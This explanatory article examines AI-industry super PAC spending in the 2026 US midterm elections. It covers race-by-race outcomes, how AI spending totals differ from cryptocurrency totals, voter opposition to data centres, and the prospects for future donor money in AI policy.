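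The table lists seven closely fought general elections in which either network had spent money, whether in the primary or in the autumn.

| Race | AI networks' money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout lost |
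| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) in the primary; Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz beat Singer |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

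Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of its four races, and Public First in two of its four. Party explains most of these results. Democrats did very well in the election, and five of the six Republicans whom either network supported in these races lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a similar finding by Fortune for the closest races.

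South Carolina was the groups' most expensive failure. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but the groups spent heavily there as Graham's seat began to look vulnerable. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham might have lost anyway, since funds that back candidates who are already struggling tend to have a bad record.

Both networks largely avoided contests like hers. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought advertising there did more to make a candidate known and shape their approach to AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group critical of corporate power, thinks the companies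 underestimated how much the public disliked them. Leading the Future was not short of money, as it still had about $34 million in its last report before the election.

### Separating AI from cryptocurrency

Published totals for "tech money" in the election range from under $80 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together |
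| $170 million | The cryptocurrency part of that sum |
| $79 million | AI super PACs of every camp, on 68 House and Senate seats |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, by Bloomberg's count |
| More than $63 million | Public First, by its own count |

The first three figures are consistent with each other, but the two networks' combined totals far exceed $79 million. By October, White's tracker had found only $23.3 million of election spending by Public First's super PACs. The group's own figure probably includes issue advertising and grants to others, such as $3 million for a committee that supported Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. The Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million covers gifts to political groups, including money the groups had not yet spent.

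Combining cryptocurrency and AI spending also distorts the losses. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that, in the competitive races called by 4 November, cryptocurrency and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing side's total was cryptocurrency money spent to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, which had nothing to do with AI policy.

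AI money is being spent on both sides. White's losses include about $2 million that the Alliance for a Better Future, a social conservative group that wants tougher AI rules, spent on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, all four of whom lost. The alliance's Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit", even though the alliance itself lobbies for guardrails.

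### What voters thought the danger was

Much of this advertising did not show voters that it concerned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 in Texas on a spot that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned only his support for technology investment to "defeat China". In the Illinois primaries, advertisements from AI and cryptocurrency groups seldom alluded to either industry (Fortune (2026)). Such messages can help elect a sympathetic candidate but can do little to change what people think AI safety means.

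Voters did have strong views on the AI industry's data centres. The side opposing them won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. In the NBC exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, 23% called the subject crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called it a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Two-thirds of voters in the same poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and that most Republicans did not want one nearby.

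Republican pollster Brent Buchanan of Cygnal reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The results probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions. Someone who voted mainly over the cost of living can also call data centres a major factor, particularly if she blames one for her electricity bill, and she might not think of either as a vote about "AI".

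The reasons people give for opposing data centres are mostly local. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 28% mentioned environmental damage such as the use of scarce water, 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% mentioned utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*). Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. This is a correlation, and some people may have come to oppose data centres because candidates they already liked did.

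The priorities Anthropic set out for Public First Action do not include water shortages or power bills, and Leading the Future's donors want more data centres. The broad definition of AI safety counts it as a harm from AI development when a data centre causes a town's wells to run dry, but the narrow definition does not. The voters who cared most about AI in 2026 were therefore applying something like the broad definition, and seem to have arrived at it without help from either network.

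Groups concerned with catastrophe quickly cited the result as support for their cause. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres stood for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI, along with rising energy prices and "Big Tech oligarchs". He may be right about some voters, but only 13% in the August survey volunteered anything close to distrust of AI itself. The vote gives politicians little basis for claiming a mandate to test whether models give weapons advice.

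The money had more influence on who will write the next laws. Public First helped elect Wiener and Rutinel, who both worked on AI laws in their states. Leading the Future achieved less. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids".

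However, a group that wants little regulation can block AI laws without a majority. Hunt pointed out after the election that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that two of his donors, Andreessen and Horowitz, gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to help Republicans. Their gifts to Leading the Future were less than half of that.

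### The money still to come

Many employees of AI companies will become rich when their employers go public, and Leicht expects some of them to spend heavily on politics. He thinks this could improve AI policy, for instance by helping 2028 presidential candidates develop serious positions on safety. But he worries that donors will have too few groups to choose from. Only a handful of safety groups have experienced political staff, a credible super PAC and contacts in Congress, and most of them favour the same tactics. New donors would either keep their money or give those groups more than they could use well, which would provoke a backlash.

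Leicht recommends first building a wider range of organisations, so that a donor who cares about catastrophic risk but accepts preemption has someone to fund. He liked the federal draft that the existing groups attacked, so he would gain allies from this change. His concern about backlash has some support. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed them. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns against the industry's money, commissioned the poll. Voters may not know who is behind the backing, however, because the funds have names like Think Big and Jobs and Democracy, which don't mention AI.

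More organisations would not make the donors more varied. Engineers at frontier AI companies are unusually likely to worry about losing control of AI, and few live beside a data centre or fear losing a call-centre job. Many would still own shares in the companies the new laws would regulate. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028.
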